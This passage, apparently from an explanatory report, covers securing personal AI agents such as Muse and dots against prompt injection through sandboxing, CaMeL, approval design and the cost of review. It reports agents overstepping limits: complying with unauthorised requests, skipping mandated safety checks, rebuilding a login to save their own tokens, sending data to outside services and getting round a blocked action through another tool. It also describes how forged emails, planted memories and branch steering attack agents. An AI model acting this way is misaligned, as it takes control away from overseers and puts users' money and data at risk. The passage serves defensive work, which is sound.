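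The best emails also fooled models they were not written for. Unchanged, they worked 63.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.4, 89.3 percent on GPT-5.2 and 92.6 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. A fraudster may therefore not need to know which agent a victim uses.

The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The assistant had instructions to act without checking with the user, which ruled out the approval requests that Muse and dots use. An attack also counted as successful when the assistant sent an email, often a routine confirmation, and models seem to take more care with payments.

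In another version, the attacker was not allowed to forge quotes or claim prior agreement and had to rely on persuasion, for example by stressing the harm a delay might do. This rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. It worked 79 percent of the time on GPT-5.2, but the attacker often broke the rules, so that figure is unreliable.

Agents also overstepped their permissions when nobody was attacking them. In 300 scenarios, a user let the assistant handle one kind of request from another person, who then asked for something outside that permission. When the models had seen no earlier requests from that person, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied in 30 to 36 percent of cases. After they had seen some ordinary requests, Sonnet 4.6 complied in 7 percent of cases, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro in about 24 percent.

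In a further 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the model to do an authorised internal task and also to send an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user had stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Clear instructions from the user can evidently prevent many unauthorised messages, at least when nobody forges further instructions in the user's name.

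### Is a complete defence impossible?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. For example, the agent would see the same email about the hotel's new payment page whether the hotel had changed its payment provider or a fraudster had taken over its mailbox.

Suppose the agent pays with probability q when it sees this text. It makes a mistake with probability q if the email is fraudulent, and with probability 1 − q if the email is genuine and it refuses to pay. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more. The paper's appendix proves this for any two situations that an agent can't tell apart, where an action is right in one and wrong in the other.

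The proof is short and sound, and it applies to more models than the earlier one in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, which covered only models that mix instructions and data. Even a model that kept the two perfectly separate couldn't determine from the email alone whether the hotel had changed its payment provider, and neither could a human accountant. Better training can't remove this limit, which isn't specific to language models.

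A human accountant would normally look for more evidence, perhaps by phoning the hotel on a number from an old invoice. An agent's software could compare the payee's name with the hotel's, check a digital signature or ask the user. If the check gives different results in the two situations, the agent can pay in one and refuse in the other, and the proof no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't establish that indistinguishable situations exist for every agent.

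The forged permissions that worked so well in the experiment should be fairly easy to expose, because software could search the user's sent mail for the quoted message and find that it doesn't exist.

Some lies are harder to check. Matching the payee's name, for example, won't expose a fake hotel that has a bank account in its own name. Attackers can also keep inventing claims that existing checks don't cover. But an agent only needs to check the few claims that would lead it to pay, send or reveal something, and it can hold back when a check fails. This will delay or block some honest requests.

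The proof doesn't show how much harm those mistakes would do. A wrongful refusal might waste a few minutes of the Lisbon user's time, while a wrongful payment costs €400. If a reliable check takes €2 worth of the user's time, it is worth doing whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.5 percent. The proof rules out an agent that acts on unverified claims and never makes a mistake, but it doesn't rule out one that rarely loses much money.

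### Why falling rates still matter

OpenAI thinks that finding and fixing weaknesses faster can make attacks harder and more expensive, even without a complete solution. Anthropic says its adaptive tests deliberately favor attackers. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they face, and every extra attempt raises the chance that someone will notice.

Lower success rates can make some frauds unprofitable. Suppose a fraudster spends €1,000 to break into a hotel's mailbox and build a payment page, then sends a forged message to 1,000 agents, each with a €400 room to pay for. The fraudster takes €4,000 if 1 percent of the attempts succeed, but only €400, less than the fraud cost, if 0.1 percent do.

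Lowering the success rate of a fraud helps less when the fraud is cheap to repeat. A fraudster who can send ten times as many messages at no extra cost can make up for a tenfold fall in the success rate. As products like Muse and dots spread, the messages will also reach more agents that can make payments.

An agent that ignores 999 out of 1,000 fraudulent messages still has access to its owner's mailbox and card when it falls for the other one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends that developers keep improving models, but treat them as untrusted components and enforce security rules in the surrounding system.

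## How can a system limit the harm a deceived agent can do?

A system can limit the harm by giving the agent only the access its task needs and enforcing those limits in ordinary software that the model cannot change. Developers who work this way assume that a planted message will eventually fool the model, so they consider what it could then do with its tools, accounts and network connections, and remove any access the task does not need.

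Tarek Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the company started from the assumption that any such agent will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Microsoft came to the same view after a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. Jaloza (2026) writes in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits.

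### Rules the model cannot change

A rule such as "never pay a new payee" is much harder to get around if the payment software enforces it than if a developer writes it in the agent's instructions. The model reads those instructions in the same context as the fraudster's email, and it may follow the email instead. The payment software receives a payee and an amount, and refuses the payment if they don't match a stored list. It never processes the fraudster's explanation, so making the explanation more persuasive doesn't help.

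Instructions can fail even without an attack. Microsoft told its agent to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, a simulated computer on a larger one. In one run, a logging service failed after the third check. The agent decided the situation resembled an earlier, safe one and shut the machine down anyway. It had permission to do this, and only its instructions required the remaining checks.

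The rules also have to run somewhere the agent can't reach. Microsoft at first kept the controlling software on the same machine as the code the agent wrote. During an early test, the agent lost access to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, because its access token expired. The agent read the controlling software's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens in its own files. Microsoft has since moved the agent's code to a separate virtual machine.

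### Narrower and shorter access

Least privilege means giving software only the access its current task needs. Gmail can't limit an agent's access to one hotel's messages, but the agent's maker can put a filter between Gmail and the model. For the Lisbon booking, the filter could pass on only emails from the chosen hotel. A deceived agent then couldn't hand over password-reset emails from other companies. The filter would still let through the forged payment request, because the fraudster sends it from the hotel's own account.

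Developers can also split the permissions to read and to act into narrower ones. An agent that can save drafts but not send them can write a message to the hotel for the user to send. An agent that can create calendar entries may not need to delete any. Microsoft currently lets its agent read without asking, requires a person's approval for every change and blocks deletions.

Access that expires after each task protects the user between tasks. If the agent's permission to pay ends with the Lisbon booking, the agent can't pay a forged invoice that arrives the next week. But expiry doesn't stop the fraud involving the forged reply about the €400, because that reply arrives during the booking, when the permission is still valid.

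It is safer to set the agent's permissions for a task based on the user's own words, before the agent opens anything from a stranger. If the agent requests extra permissions after reading a fraudster's message, the fraudster can influence the request. However, when permissions are set in advance, the agent may lack one that it turns out to need.

### Keys the agent never holds

An agent can use an account without having its password or access token. The agent's software puts a meaningless substitute in the request, and a program outside the agent's computer replaces it with the real token just before the request goes out. The substitute is useless to an attacker who persuades the agent to reveal it.

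Each of Microsoft's substitutes works only once, for a single tool call with one destination and one operation. A substitute issued for saving code to one project can't open another project on the same site.

Like hiding a password, keeping the real token in a program outside the agent does little to prevent misuse of the account, because that program will attach the token to any payment that looks permitted.

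An agent can also come across secrets in ordinary text. Microsoft's agent found a password in a customer's files, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. This left copies of the password in several places that nobody would think to check when replacing old passwords. A personal agent has the same problem with login codes and reset links in a mailbox. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognisable secrets before the text reaches the model. A similar filter on a mailbox would protect the user's accounts, but the user would have to type in each login code.

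### A separate computer with few ways out

When an agent runs on its own computer, a harmful file it downloads can't reach the files on its owner's laptop. A separate computer would have contained much of the damage in the experiment by Li and colleagues in which an agent ran a suspicious file in all ten trials. It wouldn't protect any email account the agent was signed in to.

A separate computer can still send data anywhere unless its connections are restricted. Microsoft's agent once had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the picture to a free text-recognition service it found on the internet. The picture was a test image, but it could have contained a customer's data. Microsoft now blocks all outbound connections except those it has approved.

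A list of approved destinations doesn't stop every leak. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got data out through an approved service that could fetch pages from any site. Criminals also use approved services, so an agent allowed to use Gmail can send passport details to a fraudster's Gmail address. The software therefore needs to check the recipient as well as the service. It also has to cover every route, because an agent blocked from using the email tool can still send messages through a browser signed in to the same mailbox. Microsoft recently fixed a flaw of this kind that let its agent carry out a blocked action through a different tool.

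OpenAI offers optional, tighter restrictions on ChatGPT. *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users gained a Lockdown Mode in June 2026 to curb data theft by prompt injection. The workplace version came first. It lets administrators choose which apps are available and which actions are allowed in each, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*.

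| Measure | An attack it stops | An attack it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Mail from the chosen hotel only | Taking other companies' password-reset emails | A forged payment request from the hotel's account |
| Drafting without sending | A request for a loan sent to the user's friends | Copying private details into a web form |
| Access that expires | A forged invoice that arrives after the booking | A fraud during the booking |
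| Substitute tokens | Theft of a password or access token | Misuse of the account through the agent |
| A separate computer | Malware reaching the owner's own files | Harm inside connected accounts |
| Approved destinations only | Sending data to an unknown server | Sending data to a fraudster's account at an approved service |

The forged request for €400 could get past all six, so the software also has to check the payee.

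### How Muse is built

Each Muse account has its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser and storage. Meta divides the machine into two parts. The agent works in an isolated part called the runtime cell, which contains the software that runs its loop, the user's working files and any code the agent writes. Meta expects the cell to process untrusted content. The credential store and safety services are in the other part.

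The division should hold even if an attacker gains complete control of the cell. On Linux, the root account can normally do anything. Muse's cell has its own root account, but that account has no special powers outside the cell. The cell also can't inspect other programs' memory or reconfigure the network. A separate service uses its own models and classifiers to check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats.

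Everything that leaves the machine has to pass a component called Sentinel. When Muse emails the Lisbon hotel about the midnight arrival, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The model writes a tool call to send the email. The software in the cell prepares the request without the real access token.
2. Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action. If it finds one, it lets the request through.
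3. If no policy covers the action, Sentinel asks the user, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). It blocks the request if the user refuses.
4. Sentinel adds the real token at the network boundary, so the agent never holds it, as Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, explains.

Sheasha writes that the agent cannot override Sentinel. But an attacker may not need to override it if a policy already allows the harmful action. If the user has given Muse standing permission to email hotels, a message that cancels the user's real reservation would look much like one asking about check-in times. Sentinel works best when the destination or kind of action is unusual.

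The design also requires users to trust Meta. Meta's rules forbid employees from looking inside the machines, but David Singleton, the vice president of engineering responsible for Muse, has acknowledged that Meta could technically do so. Meta plans to offer a "Confidential VM" later in 2026, with keys held by the users. This would protect users against Meta and anyone who broke into Meta, but a deceived agent would still have the same permissions.

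### Faults found in Muse

Meta's employees used Muse for months before its launch on September 8. Sheasha admits that letting it run unattended with access to their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reported that prompt injection occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before the launch.

Meta says it strengthened Muse against the problems its staff and outside researchers found, but no single patch can fix prompt injection, and Sheasha expects further mistakes. On launch day Meta opened its reward programme to everyone. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. A fraudster would have to steal €400 from each of hundreds of people to earn as much, so a skilled attacker has a good reason to report a flaw, though a weaker one if the flaw would work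 on millions of accounts.

The best-documented fault was in the Mac app, which Meta released on September 17. Four days later Patrick Wardle, who runs the Mac security organisation Objective-See Foundation, showed that malware on a user's Mac could take over Muse. The malware could change an undocumented setting that controlled where the app sent the user's speech for transcription, and capture the token that the app used to control the agent. It needed no special macOS permissions. In a demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked session to get the location of a linked iPhone.

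Meta removed the setting from the released app within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix on September 22. Singleton pointed out that an attacker couldn't exploit the flaw remotely, because the malware had to be running on the Mac already. But Wardle noted that fraudsters often trick people into pasting a harmful command into their own computers.

Columbus reports that the flaw did not defeat the protections in Meta's cloud. The attack didn't need to defeat them, because the stolen token let the thief give Muse orders as its owner. Hiding the Gmail token from the agent was no help for the same reason. A personal agent's security therefore also depends on the phone or laptop its owner uses to instruct it.

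### How OpenAI's dots are built

Each dot also has its own computer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace, secure sign-ins, Custom Rules and a separate check before a dot acts. Custom Rules let users decide what a dot may do on its own, so the Lisbon user might let it add calendar entries but require it to ask before sending email.

A dot can't use an account on a website until its user signs in there through the dot's own browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the process:

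- **Before the sign-in:** a second model checks the request, and the place where the password would go, for signs of phishing. The user can also look at the web address and the page itself.
- **During the sign-in:** the user types the password into a secure form, which sends it directly to the browser. The main model doesn't see it.
- **After the sign-in:** the user can end the dot's session early by clearing the site's data.

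Having a second model check the sign-in should help against the fake Wells Fargo email that led Perplexity's Comet to open a phishing page and prompt its user to log in. The second model can make mistakes too, but it checks only the sign-in and doesn't also have to complete the user's task.

By default, the browser requests permission before it opens a new website. Users can let ChatGPT approve addresses that look safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Permission to open a hotel's site doesn't include permission to book a room there. These controls would reveal a strange address but could miss a fake hotel site with an ordinary one.

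Planted memories are harder to deal with. Xcelcor reports that users can't currently view or delete a dot's individual memories. If the Lisbon fraudster gets a dot to remember a false payment page, the user can't find and delete that memory. Turning off memory in ChatGPT stops ChatGPT from sharing memories with the dot but doesn't delete the ones the dot already has.

### The Rule of Two

Muse and dots allow a wide range of tasks and check actions as they arise. Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a simpler guide for developers deciding beforehand what to allow. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent may combine at most two of three abilities in a session: reading untrusted content, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and acting on the outside world.

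Meta's examples show how a developer might limit what an agent can access. A research assistant can browse the web and send requests if it runs on an isolated computer without private data. A programming agent can work on sensitive internal systems if a filter keeps out text from untrusted authors.

An agent can also have different abilities at different stages of a task. For the Lisbon booking, one session could compare hotels on the web without access to the mailbox, calendar or card. A new session could then receive the chosen hotel's name and price, and pay without opening any web pages.

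However, the name and price still come from a stranger's website. If the first session passes on a written summary, it can include instructions planted on the site, and the second session will read them while it has access to the card. Saved memories can carry instructions between sessions in the same way. The first session should therefore pass on only a few fixed fields, such as a name of limited length and a number, and the software should record that they came from the web.

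### Planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich develop this idea much further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduces a design called CaMeL. The name stands for "capabilities for machine learning", and the design borrows from the same computer security tradition as Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted content, which a quarantined model without tools reads instead. Ordinary software passes values between them without showing the content to the privileged model.

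Two models alone are not enough. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. If an attacker has changed the address in the notes, the agent follows the right plan and sends the document to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program that lists the tool calls and the order in which they should happen.
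2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries it out one step at a time.
3. When a step requires information from an email or web page, the quarantined model extracts it into a fixed form, such as a date, a price or a yes-or-no answer.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who are allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the security policies. If the call breaks a policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

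The labels carry over when the program combines two values. If it computes a new value z from x and y, then:

Sources of z = sources of x ∪ sources of y

Permitted readers of z = permitted readers of x ∩ permitted readers of y

The symbol ∪ means that z has all the sources of both values, and ∩ means that only people allowed to read both values may read z. If a message combines the hotel's address with a passport number that only the user may read, then only the user may read the message. An attacker can't remove this restriction by getting the quarantined model to reword the text, because the interpreter keeps the labels outside the model.

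### The Lisbon booking in CaMeL

The privileged model sees only the user's request to find a room for about €400, pay for it and add it to the calendar. It might write this plan:

1. Get the dates and the venue from the calendar entry for the conference.
2. Search for nearby hotels, and extract each one's name, price and payment page.
3. Choose the closest hotel that costs no more than €400.
4. Email the hotel to ask whether a guest can arrive at midnight, and extract "yes" or "no" from the reply.
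5. If the answer is "yes", pay through the page found in step 2.
6. Add the hotel and the dates to the calendar.

The fraudster who controls the hotel's mailbox now replies that a late arrival is fine and that the payment page has changed. The reply may deceive the quarantined model, but step 4 lets the model return only "yes" or "no". The program has no way to receive a new payment page, so it uses the one from step 2. The fraudster could answer "no" and spoil the booking, but couldn't collect the money.

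A different plan might be less safe. Many small hotels send a payment link by email, so the model might write a step that extracts the link from the reply. The link would then be labeled as coming from an email. A policy that accepts payment pages only from the user or the original listing would stop the payment, while one that accepts links from the hotel's address would let the fraud through. The label is correct in both cases, because the link did come from the hotel's account, but it can't show who was using the account.

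CaMeL is also weak against a fake hotel. The agent would find the hotel's website in step 2 and pay the fraudster in step 5, without departing from its plan. A policy against paying anyone found on the web would prevent this, but it would also block nearly every booking at a hotel that the user hasn't visited before.

### How well CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues report that an agent using CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security, while an undefended agent solved 84 percent. The first version of their paper reported 67 percent for CaMeL. CaMeL also exchanges nearly three times as much text with the models, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

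"Provable security" here means that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan or break the policies, however persuasive it is. Unlike a low attack success rate, this guarantee doesn't weaken as an attacker sends more messages. But it covers only what the policies forbid. An attacker can still make the quarantined model summarise an email wrongly, and some information can leak through the program's behaviour. For example, if the program loads a web page once for each unread message, the page's owner can count the messages.

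The usefulness figure may be too high for a personal agent. AgentDojo's tasks mostly use well-defined tools, and the model can plan them in advance. But booking a room at a small hotel requires an agent to look at a screen, click and see what happens, which seems to rule out planning every step beforehand.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues describe a design in which a planner writes the whole plan before it sees the screen, with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a sold-out room. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, the design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models and improved some smaller open models by up to 19 percent. Losing at least two fifths of a leading model's performance would be hard to sell to consumers, though it may be worth accepting for payments alone.

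The branches also allow a new kind of attack, which the researchers call branch steering. A web page can't add a step to the plan, but it can influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the plan is to book a second, more expensive hotel when the first is full, a false "sold out" notice could make the agent book the second.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a more flexible system called FIDES. It also labels data and hides untrusted text from the planning model by default, but the model can read the text if necessary. FIDES then marks the model's context as untrusted and can block actions that require a trusted context, such as payments.

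### When isolation discards the truth

The main objection to strict isolation is that strangers' messages often contain information the user needs. Suppose a burst pipe closes the Lisbon hotel. The manager replies that a midnight arrival is fine, but that guests will stay at a sister hotel two streets away and should pay there. Following its plan, the agent extracts only the "yes", pays the closed hotel and puts its address in the calendar. The user arrives at midnight to find the hotel closed, because the agent ignored the rest of an honest email.

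CaMeL fails completely when the task is to do whatever an email asks, as some AgentDojo tasks require. The privileged model can't plan for these tasks because it never receives the email. The agent therefore can't work through a genuine to-do list emailed by a colleague, but the same restriction would also stop the attack by Chen and colleagues, in which an agent worked through a to-do list and paid the attacker.

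The simplest reply to the objection is to let the quarantined model report that a message contains something the plan doesn't cover. The software can then pause and show the user the email without passing it to the planner. This would have saved the Lisbon user, and it gives fraudsters no way to pay themselves. But it also lets anyone interrupt the user at will, and people who are interrupted too often tend to approve what they're shown without reading it.

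A system could also decide how much evidence to require based on what the information would change. It could let the agent add the new address from the manager's email to the calendar as a note, because the user can easily correct a mistake there, but require stronger evidence before changing the payee. This keeps most of the useful information, although a false address can also do harm if it sends someone to the wrong place at night.

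The software can also look for evidence outside the sender's control. It might check whether the booking site shows the change, or ask the user to call the number in the original listing. These checks fail if the fraudster also controls the listing, and some small hotels have no second channel.

How strict the limits should be depends on the action. An agent that only compares hotels can read freely if it has no private data, and a wrong recommendation does little harm. Before a payment to a new payee, a short delay is usually worthwhile. The delay matters more if the hotel will release the room within the hour, but a fraudster would also claim such a deadline.

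## When should the user have to approve an action?

A user should have to approve an action when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, and when the approval request shows enough for them to notice the mistake. For example, an agent should ask before paying €400 to an unfamiliar hotel, but not before opening the hotel's website. Asking about both is worse than asking only about the payment, because people stop reading requests that come too often.

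### What approval can protect

An approval request pauses the agent until the user accepts or refuses a proposed action. It helps only if the user sees the true recipient, amount and purpose, and can judge them. Suppose the forged email about the new payment page has misled the Lisbon agent. A request that reads "Pay €400 for your hotel in Lisbon?" looks fine, because the user did ask for a €400 room. If the request also named the account holder and stated that the payment details came from an email, the user would have a reason to phone the hotel.

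Approval is much weaker against the fake hotel. The request could show the correct payee, price and dates, and the user would probably accept because they have never heard of any of the small hotels in Lisbon. Approval also can't prevent harm done before the request, such as the agent typing a passport number into a fraudulent form.

Some approval requests don't give the user enough information to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative approval requests. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Similarly, "Complete the checkout?" doesn't tell the user the seller or the price.

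Supervision helps people who pay attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. A Lisbon user who carefully checks the payment may still miss that the agent chose a non-refundable rate when a refundable one cost the same.

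### Approval fatigue

People who face many requests gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The problem is older than AI agents. Earlier research on security warnings and privacy notices, summarised in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), found that people often overlooked or misunderstood permissions and that repeated notices became a heavy burden.

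The largest body of data on agents comes from programming. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code accepted 93 percent of its permission requests according to an earlier company figure, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures don't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably for harmless commands. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented, so they were evidently willing to refuse some things. (A plan is also easier to disagree with than a command.)

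In an experiment for Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

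Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also knew that a bad command in the test environment couldn't damage anything of theirs, and people may well be more careful with their own money. Still, the test environment doesn't easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent, because it was the same throughout the session.

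In its earlier article, Anthropic was more cautious about replacing human review with an automated check. In a test, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic wrote that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the check is "arguably a regression".

Many users avoid approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of its 290 reports. Some of those users knew the risk but preferred it to answering hundreds of requests per session.

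Telling people to concentrate probably won't solve this. In December 2025 OpenAI advised users of its Atlas browser to take a moment to check each confirmation request. The advice is sensible, but *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, found that participants often didn't notice when their oversight had lapsed.

Yan's experiment is closer to what a Muse or dots user does. It involved 113 Americans from outside the software industry, each of whom supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants in one group had to decide on all 18, and they approved 40 percent of the unrequested ones:

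| Unrequested action | Share of the group who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because a traveller might want the insurance. None of the actions was fraudulent, and the participants weren't spending their own money. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they read plain descriptions instead of shell commands and made only 18 decisions. They took about 142 seconds in total, or 8 seconds per decision, which is enough time to read a payee's name but not to look it up.

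### Choosing what to ask about

Developers can reduce the number of requests in several ways. For the Lisbon booking, the options would work roughly like this:

| What the user approves | Requests during the booking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Dozens | The user stops reading them |
| Certain types or amounts | Two: the email and the payment | Harm can come from an action outside the listed types |
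| The plan, once | One, before the agent starts | The user can't yet see the payee or the final price |
| Standing rules, set in advance | None, if a rule allows hotel bookings | The rule may not suit the next case |

When the user approves a plan, a fraudster can't yet have influenced it, an advantage the table leaves out. But a user who agrees to "book a hotel near the conference for about €400" hasn't agreed to pay a particular account. Approving a plan therefore works best when the agent also asks for separate approval of the payment.

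Standing rules, a possible remedy for fatigue, did badly in Yan's experiment. Another group of participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. This group blocked only 40 percent of the unrequested actions, while the group that decided on every action blocked 60 percent.

The main reason was that people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them later, and then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That rate was high partly because the most wary people had chosen "never" and so didn't see those requests, but this selection effect can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison wasn't fully random.

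A third group answered only the ten approval requests that a model had picked out, which included all seven unrequested actions, and blocked 54 percent of the unrequested actions. Cutting the approval requests from 18 to ten saved people some effort but did not make them more vigilant, at least over a session this short.

People also disagree about when an agent should need approval. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 percent would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. In the paper's own study, 15 people judged what an agent was allowed to do in 270 clothing and hotel purchases. When the product suited the buyer, the price was normal and returns were possible, participants still withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers. They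 were answering as a customer described to them, and two of them had co-written the paper, although leaving those two out didn't change the main pattern.

The same researchers tested when 16 models would buy without asking. The models almost always stayed within an explicit spending limit. Below that limit, price had little effect on most models' decisions unless their instructions urged caution. The models were also poor at judging whether a purchase could be undone. Under the most permissive instructions, they held back on only about a tenth of non-refundable hotel bookings. Developers should therefore make the payment software require the user's approval for any non-refundable payment, rather than leave that decision to the model.

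A more selective check may be possible. Shimizu and colleagues used a second, cheaper model to check each proposed purchase, and the user was asked to approve it only if the product information didn't settle their main concern. This stopped every purchase that rested on missing or conflicting information. Under the most permissive instructions, it produced 181 approval requests, compared with 657 if the user had been asked every time. However, the researchers wrote the product information themselves and made its gaps clear, whereas a fraudulent hotel's website would supply a reassuring answer to every concern.

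### How current products choose

OpenAI's Atlas browser, launched in October 2025, included a "logged out mode" in which the agent browsed without the user's existing cookies. The agent could not act in any account unless the user specifically approved a login, so many other approvals became unnecessary. The mode suited tasks such as comparing hotels, but checking a calendar still required a login.

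"Watch mode" in OpenAI's Atlas browser applied to sensitive sites such as banks. The agent was supposed to pause if the user left the tab where it was working. The user did not have to approve or refuse anything, and an open tab is poor evidence that somebody is reading it. When Willison tried a banking site and GitHub shortly after the launch, the agent carried on even after he switched to another application. He also objected that it is unfair to burden users with such security decisions. Atlas separately asked users to confirm purchases and emails. OpenAI scheduled the browser to stop working on August 9, 2026.

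For dots, OpenAI combines standing rules (its Custom Rules) with a check on every ChatGPT Wallet purchase, whatever the amount. The check uses Face ID, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). A face scan is good evidence that the owner is holding the phone, but not that the owner has read the payee's name. People who unlock their phones with a glance many times a day could easily approve a payment the same way.

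Meta asks for approval less often because, its executives told Axios, requests for every small action can lead people to approve them reflexively, which can undermine safety. Muse requires approval for more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has already authorised them. The evidence on fatigue supports this choice, provided that Meta sorts the actions correctly. For example, an email to a hotel may seem low-risk, but it is sensitive if it contains a passport number.

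Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing the user's review. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working computer systems themselves.

### When a review is worth its cost

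A review takes time, so it should save more than it costs:

Chance of fraud × loss prevented > cost of review

Many payments by agents are far too small to justify human review. In the records used for *Agentic Commerce Bench*, the median payment was $0.007, because agents mostly bought small pieces of data or computing. Srivastava and Paul assume that one human review costs $1, about 143 times that amount. Reviewing payments of that size would cost more than it saved even if all of them were fraudulent and the reviewer caught every one.

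The $1 cost per review is an assumption, but the conclusion holds for much cheaper reviews. At ten cents each, running the fraud detector and reviewing the payments it flagged would still cost 1.3 times the value of all the payments. At $1 per review, the break-even point is a median payment of about five cents. For tiny payments, Srivastava and Paul suggest that a person examine the agent once enough suspicious evidence has built up, instead of examining each payment.

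For the Lisbon booking, a €1 review that always catches fraud is worthwhile once the chance of fraud is above 0.25 percent. The chance is probably lower than that if the user has paid the hotel before and the account details are the same, but it could easily be higher for a new payee whose details arrived by email.

Real reviewers miss some frauds, so the average loss prevented is less than €400. If users catch only 13.6 percent of frauds, as Anthropic's testers did, review saves an average of about €54 per fraudulent payment. But a quick review also costs less than €1. At €18 an hour, the 8 seconds that Yan's participants took are worth 4 cents. Reviewing the hotel payment that quickly is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above roughly 0.07 percent. The catch rate comes from other tasks, but it shows that even an inattentive review of a €400 payment can be worthwhile.

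Each request also makes the next one less effective. Suppose the chance of fraud in the hotel payment is 1 percent, which makes the expected loss €4. A user who catches 17 percent of frauds saves 68 cents of that on average, and one who catches 5 percent saves 20 cents. If 50 trivial requests caused that decline, the user would lose 48 cents in protection, on top of about €2 worth of time. A developer who adds requests as a precaution can therefore leave the user less protected when the large payment comes.

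### A good request for the hotel payment

Approval protects only if it reaches the user through a channel the agent cannot use, as Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) argue in *I-HITL*. For the Lisbon payment, that could be a screen in the payment app on the user's phone. If the forged email had misled the agent, a well-designed request might show the following:

| Item | What the user would see | Where the software would get it |
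|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The account holder's name, with a note that the user has never paid this account | The payment service |
| Match | A warning that the account differs from the one in the hotel's listing | The listing the agent opened earlier |
| Amount | €400 in total, including taxes and fees | The payment itself |
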